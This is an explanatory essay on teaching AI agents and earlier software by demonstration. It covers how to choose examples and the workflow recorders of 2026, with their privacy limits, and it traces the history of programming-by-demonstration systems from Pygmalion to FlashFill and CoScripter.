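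The opposite mistake is to treat a careful teacher's examples as ordinary behaviour. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse. In their example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass by watching a person who takes the pavement. A literal robot assumes that the person is just getting somewhere, so it learns only a little about the grass. A pedagogic robot assumes that the person is teaching and would have walked on the grass if it were allowed, so it concludes that the grass is forbidden.

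When the person and the robot want the same outcome, a pedagogic robot that wrongly assumes the person is teaching provably does no better, on any task, than a literal robot that wrongly assumes the person is just doing the task. A person who teaches adapts to the literal robot, so that pair does at least as well as the literal robot does with someone who is just doing the task. The literal reading is by definition the best one for someone who is just doing the task, so the pedagogic robot can't do better with that person and may do worse.

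Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' coloured grid. The literal robot did slightly better even when people were trying to teach, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason is that only 70% of the people asked to teach fitted the model of a teacher better than the model of someone just doing the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop was too small to explain the whole result, so people must also differ from the model in other ways.

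This is a fairly strong case for building agents that infer little from what a person didn't show. But users can't count on having such an agent, and language models already favor some candidate rules over others. A full teaching sequence is the best protection, because if only one of the rules the agent is considering fits the examples, that rule gets 100% of the probability under all of these assumptions.

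### Picking the invoices

The first step is to write down how the agent might misunderstand the task. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a teacher watches a learner take a route through a network, then reveals one connection the learner may not know about. Some people worked out what the learner was missing, while others used rules of thumb, such as directing the learner to wherever the most points were. In an earlier study, people taught better when they were first asked to mark three connections the learner probably didn't know, and the benefit lasted after the prompts stopped.

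Most of the language models Harootonian and colleagues tested already chose much as an ideal teacher would, and the same prompt didn't reliably help them. So it seems reasonable to ask a model to suggest examples that distinguish between listed misreadings of the task, although an office job is much messier than the study's networks with numbers on them.

The obvious misreadings of the bookkeeper's recording are that she flags large invoices or that she flags urgent ones. Seven rules fit the recording if we count each condition alone and every combination joined by "and", from "over £2,500" to "from Norden, over £2,500 and due within seven days".

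She should vary the details that don't affect whether an invoice should be flagged. One more flagged invoice, from Norden but for £640 and due in 30 days, rules out six of the seven rules, which is more than another fifty large, urgent Norden invoices would rule out.

She should also include a near miss, which is an unflagged invoice that differs from a flagged one in only one way. A £4,650 invoice from another haulage firm, due in seven days, differs from one of her recorded examples only in the supplier. It eliminates rules joined by "or", such as "from Norden or over £2,500", which the small Norden invoice couldn't eliminate. It makes sense to put the near miss right beside the invoice it resembles. *Pedagogical learning* (2017), which studied how people teach text-matching patterns with sample strings, found that helpful examples came in clusters, which could make learning much easier.

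Finally, she should show any exception. If she never flags Norden's credit notes, the set needs an unflagged one, because nothing else in it would suggest that they're different. If this week's post doesn't contain all these cases, she can make up the missing ones, as long as she puts them in a sample file and not the ledger.

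## Recording a workflow and what the recording leaves out

Once the bookkeeper has picked her examples, she can record herself handling them. How much an agent can learn from the recording depends partly on what the recorder saves.

### Five kinds of evidence about one click

Suppose she clicks to flag the £4,180 invoice from Norden Freight. Here is what a recorder might save about that click, with invented details:

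| Kind of evidence | What it might contain | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse and keyboard log | Left click at (1212, 388), 2 minutes 14 seconds in | What was at that spot |
| Screen video | The pointer on a small orange icon, which then turns solid | What the icon means |
| Accessibility tree | A button named "Flag for approval" | Which invoice it belongs to, if every row has one |
| Page structure | That button inside the row for invoice NF-2043, whose status becomes "awaiting approval" | Why she chose this row |
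| Narration | "Norden, so this goes to the manager" | Where she clicked |

The log alone is enough for a macro recorder, but an agent needs to know what she clicked.

Video supplies the context, but a long recording may not fit comfortably in a model's prompt, so some systems work from selected still frames. According to *Work2Skill*, these frames can miss states that last only a moment. In the invoice task, they might miss a "possible duplicate" warning that she reads and closes.

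With the accessibility tree, the agent doesn't have to guess from a picture what the button is. But this works only if the software supports it, and an old ledger program may give no label more specific than "button". In *Work2Skill*, a snapshot of the tree also doesn't always match the screen at the instant of the click. If the list re-sorts whenever she flags something, a late snapshot could show a different supplier under her pointer.

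On a web page, the browser also holds the page structure, a tree showing which elements contain which others. Comparing the tree before and after a click shows what the click changed. Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues (2026) tested the value of this information in *cotomi Act*, a paper on a browser agent from the Japanese company NEC. They gave an agent short written descriptions of each change as it worked, such as the appearance of a "Submit" button, and its success rate on 82 web tasks rose from 40.6% to 53.3%. The agent was tracking its own actions rather than a person's, but a system reading a recording also has to work out what each click did.

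Narration is the only one of the five that directly gives her reasons.

The *Work2Skill* recorder puts video, input events and any available accessibility data on one timeline, and matches each click to a control using the pointer's position and the timing. An agent can then start from a click, look up the control's name and watch the next few seconds of video to see what happened.

### Using the record buttons

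OpenAI released *Record & Replay* on 18 June 2026, according to the release notes in its *ChatGPT Business* (2026). It runs only on Macs, and at launch it was unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It began in Codex, OpenAI's coding app. By August it also worked in ChatGPT Work, the company's tool for general office tasks, as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT can learn your repetitive tasks by watching you* reports.

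Anthropic's Record a skill followed on 21 July, also only for Macs, for subscribers to the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic had already added a recorder for browser tasks to its Chrome extension in December 2025, according to its *Release notes* (2026). The desktop recorder first worked only in Cowork, a separate mode for longer office tasks, but in September 2026 Anthropic began making everything in Cowork available from any conversation. Users of Google's Gemini Agent type the details of a task into a text box, according to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*.

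OpenAI recommends choosing a workflow that has stable steps and that the user already knows how to complete. Before recording, the user reviews a suggested prompt and can add the goal and the inputs that will change. The bookkeeper might write: "I'm going to process a week of supplier invoices. The folder and dates will be different each time, but the ledger and the naming pattern will stay the same." Without this note, the agent has to guess from one run whether the "October" in her file names is this month's date or a fixed part of the name.

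Anthropic's recorder needs two macOS permissions, one to track the mouse and keyboard and one to see the screen. It captures video, clicks, typing and, unless users mute the microphone, speech. Anthropic suggests that users talk throughout, especially about why they skip a step or how they choose between two options. In OpenAI's guide, this explanation comes after the recording, when users can add hidden preferences and decision points to the draft.

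OpenAI's recorder runs until the user stops it. Anthropic's stops after about ten minutes, with a countdown for roughly the last minute, and then sends Claude everything it has captured, as if the user had clicked "Done". Ten invoices at a minute each would use all of that time, while three or four well-chosen ones would leave time for explanation. The automatic sending also matters for privacy, because if a personal message pops up in the ninth minute, the user has to click "Discard" before the countdown ends.

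Both products then draft a skill. OpenAI's draft covers when to use the workflow, what inputs it needs, which steps to follow and how to verify the result. Anthropic's appears on a card that the user can expand to read the whole skill before saving it. If the recording overlaps with a skill the user already has, Claude proposes changes to that skill instead. Someone who has just recorded an unusual week should check the card carefully, because accepting the changes may overwrite their procedure for ordinary weeks.

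Even a good recording may show a task that the agent can't carry out. The Rundown AI tried to teach Claude to upload a large video to YouTube through Safari. Claude learned the steps, but Safari didn't support the browser actions they required, and Claude couldn't upload such a large file through Chrome.

### What no recording shows

Narration is little help with cases that don't come up during the recording. Every supplier in this week's folder already had an account in the ledger, so the bookkeeper never showed what to do with a new supplier, and nothing on her screen reminded her to mention it.

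She will probably have to add that branch when she edits the draft. In *Record and Replay*, Vaughan (2026) considers if-then rules clearer in text anyway.

She can find other gaps by searching the draft for phrases like "if required", "as appropriate" and "the correct account", each of which may mark a decision she made without explaining it. For example, one script from Oyamada and colleagues, for ordering a laptop, includes the step "For each software option, check the box if required." The earlier orders showed which boxes to tick on those occasions, but the script has no rule for deciding which software the next person needs.

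People also check things by eye. Before posting an invoice, the bookkeeper compares the total on the PDF with the total on the purchase order, but the log shows only four seconds of inactivity. If both documents are on screen, a video might suggest that she was comparing them, but it doesn't show which figures she looked at or whether she was reading a text on her phone. If she checks the invoice against a paper delivery note, the video won't show the note at all. Narration records these checks well, particularly if she also says what would have made her stop: "The total matches the order. If it didn't, I'd leave the invoice and email the supplier."

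It is harder to remember to say when the whole procedure doesn't apply. Before she pressed record, she had already decided that these were ordinary invoices. She handles credit notes differently, and if an invoice has new bank details, she phones the supplier before doing anything else. The agent sees only one case where the procedure was right, so its description of when to use the skill may well be too broad. She can narrow it afterwards, perhaps by recalling the last few times the procedure would have been a mistake.

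The recording also doesn't show which steps she would trust someone else to take alone. She didn't ask permission to post an invoice, because posting invoices is her job, but she may want the agent to ask. The sample prompts from Tom's Guide include this kind of check. For example, one tells the agent to have the user check the guests, date and time before it sends a calendar invitation. The reviewer also keeps the first few runs small when sorting files, because moving the wrong file is harder to undo than entering the wrong value in a form.

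### Watching ordinary work

An agent could pick up some of the missing cases by watching for longer. Over a few months of the bookkeeper's everyday work, a new supplier, a credit note and a small invoice from Norden will all turn up. The agent can then see how she handles each one without her planning a demonstration.

cotomi Act does this in the browser. It records what the user does on each site, switches between tabs and periodic screenshots, and removes consecutive observations that repeat each other. A language model then divides this stream into separate tasks, summarises them and uses the summaries to build an activity timeline, a task board and a wiki. The wiki holds procedures and conventions such as naming rules and preferred suppliers. The user can edit all of this, and the agent searches it when an instruction is vague or mentions something it doesn't recognise.

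Dividing the stream is difficult because the user doesn't mark where each task starts. The simplest method is to cut wherever the user stops for a while, but that could put the invoices in the same segment as an email she answered halfway through them. Oyamada and colleagues compared a version with fixed rules to one in which the language model chose the boundaries and the level of detail. Two people judged the results from 50 browsing sessions without knowing which version had produced them, and found the language model's more accurate and coherent.

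In its best-known result, cotomi Act completed 80.4% of 179 web tasks, compared with a reported 78.2% for people. The tasks came with clear instructions and tested how well the agent could operate a browser, so the score isn't evidence about learning from observation.

A separate experiment tested the learning on six kinds of task in a business system, including filtering lists, filling in forms and ordering from a catalogue. The researchers collected successful runs by an agent, rather than by people, and turned them into notes. They then gave another agent access to the notes for one kind of task, then two, and so on up to six. Without notes, the agent succeeded about 51% of the time. With notes on all six, it gained up to 10 percentage points.

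Success on catalogue orders rose far more, from 75% to 99% once the agent had 48 scripts for them, so the other kinds of task must have gained less on average. When the notes were full records of the runs, they lowered success by about two points if they covered only one kind of task, but worked best if they covered all six. Short scripts and summaries gave steadier results.

Notes on successful runs can help an agent repeat familiar procedures, and the catalogue result is impressive. It is much less clear that watching a real bookkeeper would work as well. Her day includes mistakes, interruptions and wrong turns, and Oyamada and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their system on these. The system is designed to filter out such noise by giving more weight to behaviour that recurs. That should remove stray clicks, but it could also remove the rare cases that are the main reason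 to watch for so long. If a new supplier appears once every two months, the system may discard the way she handles it as noise.

OpenAI has its own passive feature for Macs, Computer History. It logs interaction events and, according to OpenAI (2026), captures no screenshots, screen recordings or sound. Android Authority reports that it gets the events from operating-system activity and accessibility data, and contrasts it with Microsoft's Recall, which takes screenshots continuously. Computer History might therefore record the name of the button clicked in the Norden example, but it would not capture an image of the invoice or any spoken reason for the click.

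The MacStories reviewer hopes Computer History will let people say, "I just did X. Turn it into a skill." The bookkeeper could then finish a run before deciding whether it was worth teaching. The reviewer didn't yet know how well this works.

### What the recorder captures and keeps

Invoices contain other people's information, including bank details, prices and the home addresses of some sole traders. OpenAI and Anthropic tell users to keep passwords and sensitive information out of recordings, which is hard to do with a folder of real invoices. It would be safer for the bookkeeper to record the task in a test copy of the ledger, using invented invoices with the same layout as the real ones.

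Anthropic doesn't retain the video or audio after Claude reviews the recording, but it keeps a set of screenshots in the task. Deleting the task removes them. The saved skill is separate, so she should check it for supplier details before sharing it with colleagues. OpenAI's guide to Record & Replay gives no retention period.

Passive observation covers far more of a person's day. Computer History is off by default, and OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* explains that users choose which apps and websites to include. In a business, an administrator must allow the feature before anyone can turn it on. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the temporary event files stay on the Mac for up to 48 hours. The text summaries built from them remain there until the user deletes them. OpenAI's *Chronicle* describes an earlier tool that used screenshots. It deleted them after six hours, but only while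 running, so quitting the tool might have left some behind.

Keeping the summaries on the Mac gives only limited privacy. According to MacStories, when a question draws on them, the app sends their contents to OpenAI as part of the prompt. OpenAI then stores that material on its servers under the same rules as ordinary chats, according to Kaspersky's *Dear diary*. Deleting a summary from the Mac therefore probably doesn't delete what has already gone into a conversation.

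cotomi Act tries to remove personal information before it writes anything to the shared workspace. This is a sensible precaution, but it could also remove something the agent needs. If the bookkeeper always flags invoices from one particular sole trader, the supplier's name is personal information, and the rule is useless without it.

She can agree to a recording of her own work, but not on behalf of everyone who writes to her. OpenAI advises pausing Computer History during communications unless the people involved have consented. Before a deliberate recording, she can close her email and turn off notifications in less than a minute. With passive observation, she would have to remember to pause the recording whenever she opened a message, and few people are likely to keep that up.

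## How programs were inferred from demonstrations, 1975 to 2011

Cypher (1991), in *Eager*, gives two reasons why macro recorders are too literal for all but simple tasks. A macro clicks a fixed point on the screen, so it misses an icon that has moved. It also can't adapt to a new case. Suppose a user selects "William" in a letter that begins "Dear William", then "Mrs. Julie Kincaid" in one that begins "Dear Mrs. Julie Kincaid". A person can see that the next selection should be everything after "Dear", but a macro can't find "Ms. Atkins" in the third letter.

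In both cases, the macro lacks a rule for finding the right object next time, such as "the first word in the current document" or "the button named SEND". Daniel Halbert, who built SmallStar, an early system, called such a rule a data description. Some systems made the user supply these rules, and others tried to infer them.

### When the user marks what varies

Pygmalion (1975) did not infer anything from demonstrations. The user turned on a recorder and carried out the task on real values held in icons. For example, to create a program that removes the minus sign from negative numbers, she might start with −4. If she dragged the −4 from its icon instead of typing it, the recorded step referred to whatever that icon held, so the icon acted as a variable.

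Conditions required more foresight, because the user had to realise during the demonstration that other cases would need different treatment, and insert an if-then-else operator at that point, according to *Characterizing PBD Systems* by Cypher, Kosbie and Maulsby. Here she would add the test "is it less than zero?" and show what to do with −4. She could leave the other branch empty until the program first received a 7, when it would hand control back to her and she would show that 7 stays as it is. Loops also had their own command. Pygmalion could show the finished program as a kind of movie, but if she changed a step, she had to demonstrate the rest of that branch again.

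In SmallStar (1984), the user did this work after the recording. The system ran on the Xerox Star, an early office computer with a graphical desktop, and stored the user's actions as a script of words and small pictures of the objects. For each object, the user chose one data description from a sheet of possible ones, then added loops and conditions to the script by hand. If the bookkeeper had recorded herself moving one invoice into a folder, she would have replaced that invoice's name with a broader description, put the step inside a loop over all the invoices, and added a test for which ones to move. SmallStar accepted any edit without checking that the later steps still made sense.

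Topaz, a drawing tool from 1998, used dialogue boxes for the same purpose. For each object in a recorded script, the user could choose options such as "whatever is selected when the script runs" or "the result of an earlier command". Topaz inferred the choice itself only when a script created a shape and then changed it. Each later run then changed the shape it had just created, which was almost always right.

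These systems don't interpret a demonstration, so they don't misread it. In SmallStar, the bookkeeper would have written the test for flagging herself, so the system could not have confused "from Norden" with "over £2,500". But she would also have had to notice everything that varied and find the right option for it, which is most of what a programmer does. The example would mainly have given her something concrete to work on.

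### When the system guesses

Henry Lieberman's Tinker, a system for beginning programmers, went a small step further. When a new demonstration differed from the existing program, Tinker inferred that the program needed a condition and prompted the user for a test to distinguish the two cases.

Peridot, which Myers built in 1987 for designing menus and scroll bars, inferred the rules themselves. It had about 50 handwritten tests, each paired with a question for the user and an action. If someone drew a rectangle roughly in the middle of another, the test for centring succeeded and Peridot asked whether the rectangle should be centred. If the user said yes, Peridot kept it centred from then on. It could also infer loops, so after a designer put the first few items of a list into a menu, it would offer to add the rest. The questions were a weak safeguard because people tended to answer yes to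 all of them, assuming the computer was right.

Maulsby's drawing system Metamouse generalised from a single example. It treated every move as an attempt to make objects touch. When a user dragged a line to the corners of a box, Metamouse listed all the resulting contacts and ranked them. A point touching a point ranked above a point touching a line, because it was less likely to happen by chance. Contacts that the move had caused ranked above those already there. When actions repeated, Metamouse predicted a loop. It learned conditions when a step failed. For example, if it searched for a box of the right size and found none, it prompted the user for another action and stored the answer as an alternative branch. The user had to mark where each example began and approve or reject every action.

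Cypher wanted to avoid interrupting people, so his program Eager never asked a question. It ran in the background of HyperCard, an Apple program for keeping information on stacks of cards, and stored a history of meaningful events, such as "copy words 2 to 3 of line 1 of card 2".

Whenever a new event arrived, Eager searched the history for a similar one. To match, both events had to be the same command, applied to objects that formed a pattern, such as Tuesday and Wednesday or button 6 and button 7. In Cypher's example, a user collecting subject lines from messages copied words 2 to 3 from one card and words 2 to 5 from the next. Eager also received word counts from HyperCard, which showed that the first line had three words and the second had five, so it generalised the selection to "from the second word to the last".

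Eager then treated the second copy as the start of a loop's second round, and everything from the first copy up to that point as the first round. It compared each new event with the matching one in the first round. If every pair fitted a pattern, it had found a loop, and the parts that changed, such as the card number, became the variables. The matches didn't have to be exact. Eager could treat positions of 50, 72 and 91 as the sequence 50, 70, 90 with a tolerance of 2, because people don't place things precisely. It also didn't matter how the user reached a card.

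At this point an icon appeared, and Eager highlighted in green the item it predicted the user would choose next. Choosing that item confirmed the prediction with no extra step, while choosing another made Eager revise its program. When the user clicked the icon, Eager wrote a program in HyperCard's scripting language and finished the task.

The program stopped at the end of the stack because Eager had built-in knowledge that cards belong to stacks. Eager couldn't learn any other conditions. If one round didn't match another, it inferred that there was no loop.

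Cypher tested Eager on seven people, giving each of them three repetitive tasks and no explanation of the program. They carried out 17 of the 21 tasks correctly, and Eager detected the pattern in all 17, even when people changed their method partway through or went past a card and came back. Three people clicked Eager's icon as soon as it appeared, three did several more steps first, and one never clicked it.

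All of them were uncomfortable giving up control when Eager took over. In response, Cypher made it save a copy of anything it was about to change and added a mode in which it paused before each action. He also made it wait for two full rounds of a pattern before it appeared, or three if the pattern was very simple, because it had sometimes reacted to meaningless repetition.

The test is good evidence that Eager could cope with some untidiness, but it involved only seven people doing set tasks, so it can't show how often ordinary work contains loops this regular. The discomfort was also reasonable, because the green highlights show the next step but not where the program will stop. Cypher points out that someone who wanted to delete every document in a folder would be shocked if the program went on to delete every document on the disk.

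### Keeping every program that fits

Eager settled on one interpretation at a time. SMARTedit, a text editor from the University of Washington, kept all the programs that fitted the demonstration and chose its next action by a vote among them. It used version-space algebra. *Version Space Algebra and Its Application to Programming by Demonstration* (Lau, Domingos and Weld, 2000) first presented this method, and *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra* (Lau, Wolfman and colleagues, 2001) gives a fuller account.

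SMARTedit compares the editor's state before and after each action, including the text, cursor position, clipboard and any selection. It treats each action as a function that turns the first state into the second. If the user overshoots with the cursor and comes back, or mistypes a word and fixes it, the final state is the same, so the mistake does no harm.

There are far too many such functions to list, so the method builds them from small sets:

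1. An atomic space contains one simple kind of function. One holds "go to row C" for every number C, and another holds "go down C rows". Others hold "go to just before the next occurrence of this text" and "insert this text", for any text.
2. A union combines alternatives. "Go to row C" and "go down C rows" together make up the ways of choosing a row.
3. A join combines functions that work together. A row joined with a column gives a cursor position, and one action joined with the next gives a program.
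4. After each example, an update removes every function that would have produced a different result.
5. To act on new text, SMARTedit runs the surviving functions and adds up the probabilities of those that give the same result.

The join saves the most space. If a system can check each part of a program separately, it can store one list for each part instead of every combination.

A small edit shows how this works. Suppose the bookkeeper has this list of invoices:

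- Norden 4180
- Birch 800
- Calder & Co 200

She wants a running number and a slash before each amount, so the first line should become "Norden 1/4180". To keep the counts small, suppose the system always starts at the beginning of a line, searches only within that line and considers only the functions below.

| | Left after the Norden line | Left after the Birch line |
|---|---|---|
| Go forward 7 characters | 1 | 0 |
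| Go to just before "4", "41", "418" or "4180" | 4 | 0 |
| Go to just after a space, "n" and a space, and so on up to "Norden" and a space | 7 | 1 |
| Go to just before the first digit | 1 | 1 |
| **Ways to place the cursor** | **13** | **2** |
| **Ways to choose the number** | **3** | **2** |
| **Complete programs** | **39** | **4** |

The number 1 could be a constant, the line number or the number of lines she has done. Thirteen placements combined with three kinds of number make 39 programs, but the system stores only 16 items. It can store even fewer, because the seven pieces of text in the third row are all endings of "Norden" and a space, so the longest and the shortest are enough to reconstruct the rest.

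If she asks for a prediction on the Birch line after showing only the Norden line, ten of the 13 placements give no answer because they depend on text that isn't there. One moves the cursor forward 7 characters, which would put it inside the 800. The other two put it just before the 800, so with equal weights the right position wins by two votes to one.

She confirms it and the number 2, which leaves four programs. They tie on the Calder line, where "after the first space" would put the cursor before the "&" and "before the first digit" would put it before the 200. One correction settles the tie. Two programs still remain, because the line number and the count agree on every line. She would notice the difference only if she reused the program on a list with a heading.

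SMARTedit weights its votes. Its designers gave each function a starting probability, as in Bayesian updating, making searches for text more likely than fixed positions and searches for five-character strings the most likely of all. In one demonstration, a user deletes a web page's first comment, which happens to follow the word "sample". For the next comment, SMARTedit's first guess, with a probability of 36%, is to go to just after the five letters "ample". The right rule, to go to just before the four characters that open a comment, comes second with 26%. After the user corrects that guess, the right position for the third comment gets 93%.

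Lau and colleagues tried SMARTedit on 30 repetitive editing tasks and counted how many rounds it needed to see before its program handled all the remaining ones:

| Rounds needed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 to 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 19 | 1 |

These are impressive figures for 2001, but one of the researchers gave the demonstrations, so a novice would probably need to give more. A few tasks also hardly benefited, including one in which SMARTedit needed six of the seven rounds.

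SMARTedit took 19 rounds to learn to convert an array of numbers to another format because of the order of the examples. After two rounds it had a program that worked until the nineteenth, when a row of the array ended in the middle of an item. Three rounds would have been enough if the user had shown that item earlier.

### FlashFill

SMARTedit had to record each step, while FlashFill needs only the text before and after. This makes FlashFill easier to use but gives it less to learn from. Gulwani got the idea from Excel help forums and wanted software to take the place of the experts who answered questions there (*Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, 2011). People on the forums usually described what they wanted by giving a few examples. An expert replied with a formula, the user found a row where it failed, and the exchange could go on for days.

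FlashFill searches for programs in a small language made for this job. A program builds its output by joining pieces, each of which can be fixed text, a part of the input, or a loop that repeats a smaller pattern. The start and end of a copied part can each be given as a number of characters from either end of the input, or as a landmark such as "just before the first number". One program in the paper takes "CHORE BOY HD SC SPNG 1 PK" and returns "1 PK" by copying everything from the first number to the end. Another turns "International Business Machines" into "IBM" by looping over the capital letters.

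A program can also have conditions. To tidy a column of phone numbers, it can check whether an entry contains three groups of digits, and add the area code 425 if it doesn't.

One example fits a huge number of these programs. An output of 20 characters can be cut into pieces in 2¹⁹ = 524,288 ways, and there may be many ways to produce each piece. But all these pieces come from only 210 stretches of text, each defined by where it starts and ends in the output. FlashFill therefore stores a graph with a point at every position in the output and a link for each stretch. Each link lists all the ways to produce its stretch, and any path from the first point to the last, with one choice from each link's list, is a complete program. For text copied from the input, FlashFill lists the ways to specify the start and the end separately, so 30 ways to specify each take up 60 entries but represent 900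 ways to copy the same text.

When the user gives a second example, FlashFill builds another graph and keeps only the programs that appear in both graphs. If none do, it treats the examples as different cases and looks for a condition that separates them.

The system still has to choose one of the programs that fit the examples. Gulwani's method ranks programs with fewer pieces higher. It ranks copying from the input above inserting fixed text, because text that appears in both the input and the output is probably not there by chance. To locate text, it ranks landmarks above character counts, the start or end of the input above other landmarks, and broad landmarks such as "letters or digits" above narrow ones such as "digits".

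These preferences are sensible, but they can pick the wrong program. Suppose the bookkeeper lists her invoice files in a spreadsheet and wants to rename each one to its invoice number. Some suppliers put the number first and others put it last. She fills in the first row:

| Old name | Wanted | Result after one example | Result after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2043 Norden | 2043 | given | given |
| Birch 877 | 877 | Birch | given |
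| 3310 Calder | 3310 | 3310 | 3310 |
| Elder Print 415 | 415 | Elder | 415 |

The ranking favours a program that starts at the beginning of the name and stops at the end of the first run of letters or digits. That program gives "2043" for the first file but "Birch" for the second. "Copy the first number" is also in the graph, but it ranks lower because its landmark is narrower and isn't the start of the name. When she types 877 in the second row, every program that starts at the beginning of the name is eliminated, and copying the number ranks first.

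Another file might be called "Unit 7 Joinery 310". "Copy the first number" and "copy the last number" both fit her two examples, but here the first gives 7 and the second gives 310. Gulwani's prototype ran all the surviving programs on every row and highlighted cells where their results differed, so she would know to check this one. She would only need to rule out programs that gave a wrong answer somewhere in her spreadsheet. This is an advantage over inferring a program for next week's invoices, which nobody can check in advance.

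The prototype was an Excel 2010 add-in called QuickCode. Gulwani tested it on more than 100 tasks from help forums and the Excel team. It typically needed only one round of examples if the user started with an example of each format in the column. No task took more than four rounds or ten examples, and rounds averaged less than a tenth of a second.

Gulwani, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call the version in Excel 2013 a first mass-market product for this kind of programming. In *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, Singh and Gulwani (2015) used machine learning to rank candidate programs. On more than 175 tasks, this cut the average number of examples needed from 4.17 to 1.48, and a single example was enough for 74% of the tasks. The improvement came entirely from better guesses about what people usually want, since the examples contained no more information than before.

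### More expressive languages need more evidence

A language that can express more programs can handle more tasks, but it also gives every example more possible explanations. Lau and colleagues quote a standard result that puts a number on this. If a language has N programs, and the examples are a random sample of the cases that will come up, it is enough to have

m > (1/ε) × (ln N + ln(1/δ))

examples to be confident that any program which fits them all will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases. Here δ is the chance that this guarantee fails, and ln is the natural logarithm. For an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, a language of 1,000 programs needs 100 examples, and a language of a million needs 169.

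The number of examples needed grows slowly compared with the number of possible programs, but users won't give 100 examples to rename some files. Systems that learn from one or two examples have to rely on a narrow language, a good ranking of the programs that fit the examples, or both.

Eager relied on a narrow language, from which Cypher deliberately left out conditions. If the language had allowed them, a step that didn't match the previous round could have been a branch rather than evidence against a loop. FlashFill allows conditions, so a program could treat every example as a special case, like the rule that flags only the three Norden invoices already seen. Gulwani's method therefore groups the examples into as few cases as it can.

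When the user does less, the system also has more possible programs to search. In the version of SMARTedit that Lau and colleagues mainly tested, the user pressed a button before and after each round of a loop. They also built a version that monitored the user's actions continuously, like Eager. It had to consider every starting point and length for the loop, so the number of sets it stored grew with the cube of the number of actions. They found this version less useful in practice, mainly because each new action might be the start of another program.

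But a larger language doesn't always need many more examples. *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* (Gulwani, Harris and Singh, 2012) extended FlashFill to let programs look things up in tables. With a table of month names and another of endings such as "st" and "th", the extended system could turn "6-3-2008" into "Jun 3rd, 2008", which the original language couldn't do in general. About 10²⁰ expressions typically fitted the examples for a task, but none of the roughly 50 test tasks needed more than three examples, and 70% needed only one. The tables added many possible programs, but they also made the right one simple enough for the ranking to find.

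If the language is too small to express the user's rule, the system may find a different rule that happens to fit. One of Gulwani's colleagues, Ben Zorn, had a list of web pages with the number of visits to each, and wanted to count only those in a folder called "pictures". FlashFill's language could not test for that word. The program it produced still filled the column correctly by testing for six slashes in the address, which every page in the folder had and no other page did. Zorn could not have spotted the mistake from his examples or the finished column, but the program would have given the wrong answer for any picture page saved one folder higher up.

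## Why demonstrated programs broke and were little used

FlashFill was unusual in reaching ordinary users. In January 2008, five years before it appeared in Excel, Tessa Lau of IBM looked back at three systems she had helped build. In *Why PBD Systems Fail*, Lau (2008) observes that programming by demonstration (PBD) had produced many research papers but no widely adopted technology. She blames much of this on poor usability. For example, her team had rebuilt SMARTedit inside a word processor based on OpenOffice, but users found it too hard to use and the feature never shipped.

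### Failures that users couldn't see or fix

SMARTedit kept only the programs that fitted every example, so one bad example could eliminate them all. Suppose the bookkeeper numbers her list of invoices again and, after the Norden line, clicks one character too far left, producing "Birch2/ 800" instead of "Birch 2/800". None of the 39 programs that fitted the Norden line would put the cursor there, so SMARTedit discards them all and stops making predictions.

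The same thing happened when the user made no mistake but wanted something that SMARTedit's language couldn't express. Either way, she had to start a new macro, probably without knowing what had gone wrong. Lau advises that systems detect failure and "fail gracefully". Allowing for a small chance of error in each example would help when the user slips, but not when the language can't express the program she wants.

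Users also had little patience for giving more examples. Those in one study, reported in *PBD using version space algebra*, didn't want to demonstrate more than one or two rounds, but 12 of SMARTedit's 30 test tasks needed more.

Lau's second system, Sheepdog, learned Windows administration from recordings of experts. After several recordings of them fixing a laptop's network settings, it could apply the right settings whatever the laptop's initial configuration. It stored the procedure as a set of linked states, and the probability of moving from one state to another depended on what was on the screen. Users couldn't read this model, so they had to run a procedure to find out what it would do. To correct it, they had to record another run and retrain the system.

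System administrators worried that a procedure they sent to a client might wipe the client's hard disk. Lau notes that 99% accuracy is little comfort if the remaining 1% can be destructive. Small error rates also add up over a long task. If each step has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a 32-action procedure, the average length of the office recordings in Work2Skill, will finish without an error only about 72% of the time.

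SMARTedit showed users its instructions, but they included lines such as "set the CharWeight to 1", which meant "make the text bold". Users would have preferred summaries such as "delete all hyperlinks". They also wanted to edit a wrong step directly instead of giving another example. Lau therefore recommends showing people a model of the task that they can understand and easily correct.

She also recommends letting people automate part of a task and do the rest themselves. Early versions of Sheepdog treated everything the user did as part of the procedure, so an unexpected instant message could make them fail.

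### CoScripter's readable steps

The third system, CoScripter, already followed much of this advice. It was an add-on for the Firefox browser that recorded web actions as plain sentences. By default, it put each script on a shared wiki, where other people could run, copy or edit it.

Udell (2007), in *the social scripting continuum*, reproduces Lau's script for updating a Facebook status. Its steps include entering an email address and password, clicking the "Login" button and clicking the "Profile" link. In the original version, the login step was to click "Password" instead. Anyone who has logged in to a website could spot that mistake, but an error in Sheepdog's network of probabilities would be invisible.

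CoScripter users could run a script all at once or one step at a time. If a step contained the word "you", CoScripter paused for the user to do it, which was useful for passwords. It also kept a small personal database for each user. When someone recording a script typed a value from their database, such as a phone number, the script referred to the database entry instead of the value itself. If a colleague then ran the script, it used the colleague's own number.

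In *CoScripter*, Leshed, Haber and colleagues studied the tool's use inside a large company for more than ten months. Interviews with 18 employees beforehand showed a clear need for something like it. Fourteen described dealing with the online expenses system, and 13 said they learned procedures partly by trial and error.

Few people kept using CoScripter. About 1,200 employees registered and 601 tried it, but only 54 were active users at the time of the analysis. Active users had run scripts at least five times, over a week or more, and had used CoScripter in the past two months. Another 43 had once been active, and the other 504 never had.

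The people who did adopt it often had very repetitive work. One filled in the same registration form 20 to 30 times a day. Another created reports by choosing eight checkboxes from about forty, and stopped using his script after five months because he had memorised the steps. Sharing was also fairly successful, with 78% of users running a script someone else had written. But other people edited, rated, tagged or commented on fewer than 10% of the scripts, so making scripts readable led to little collaborative repair.

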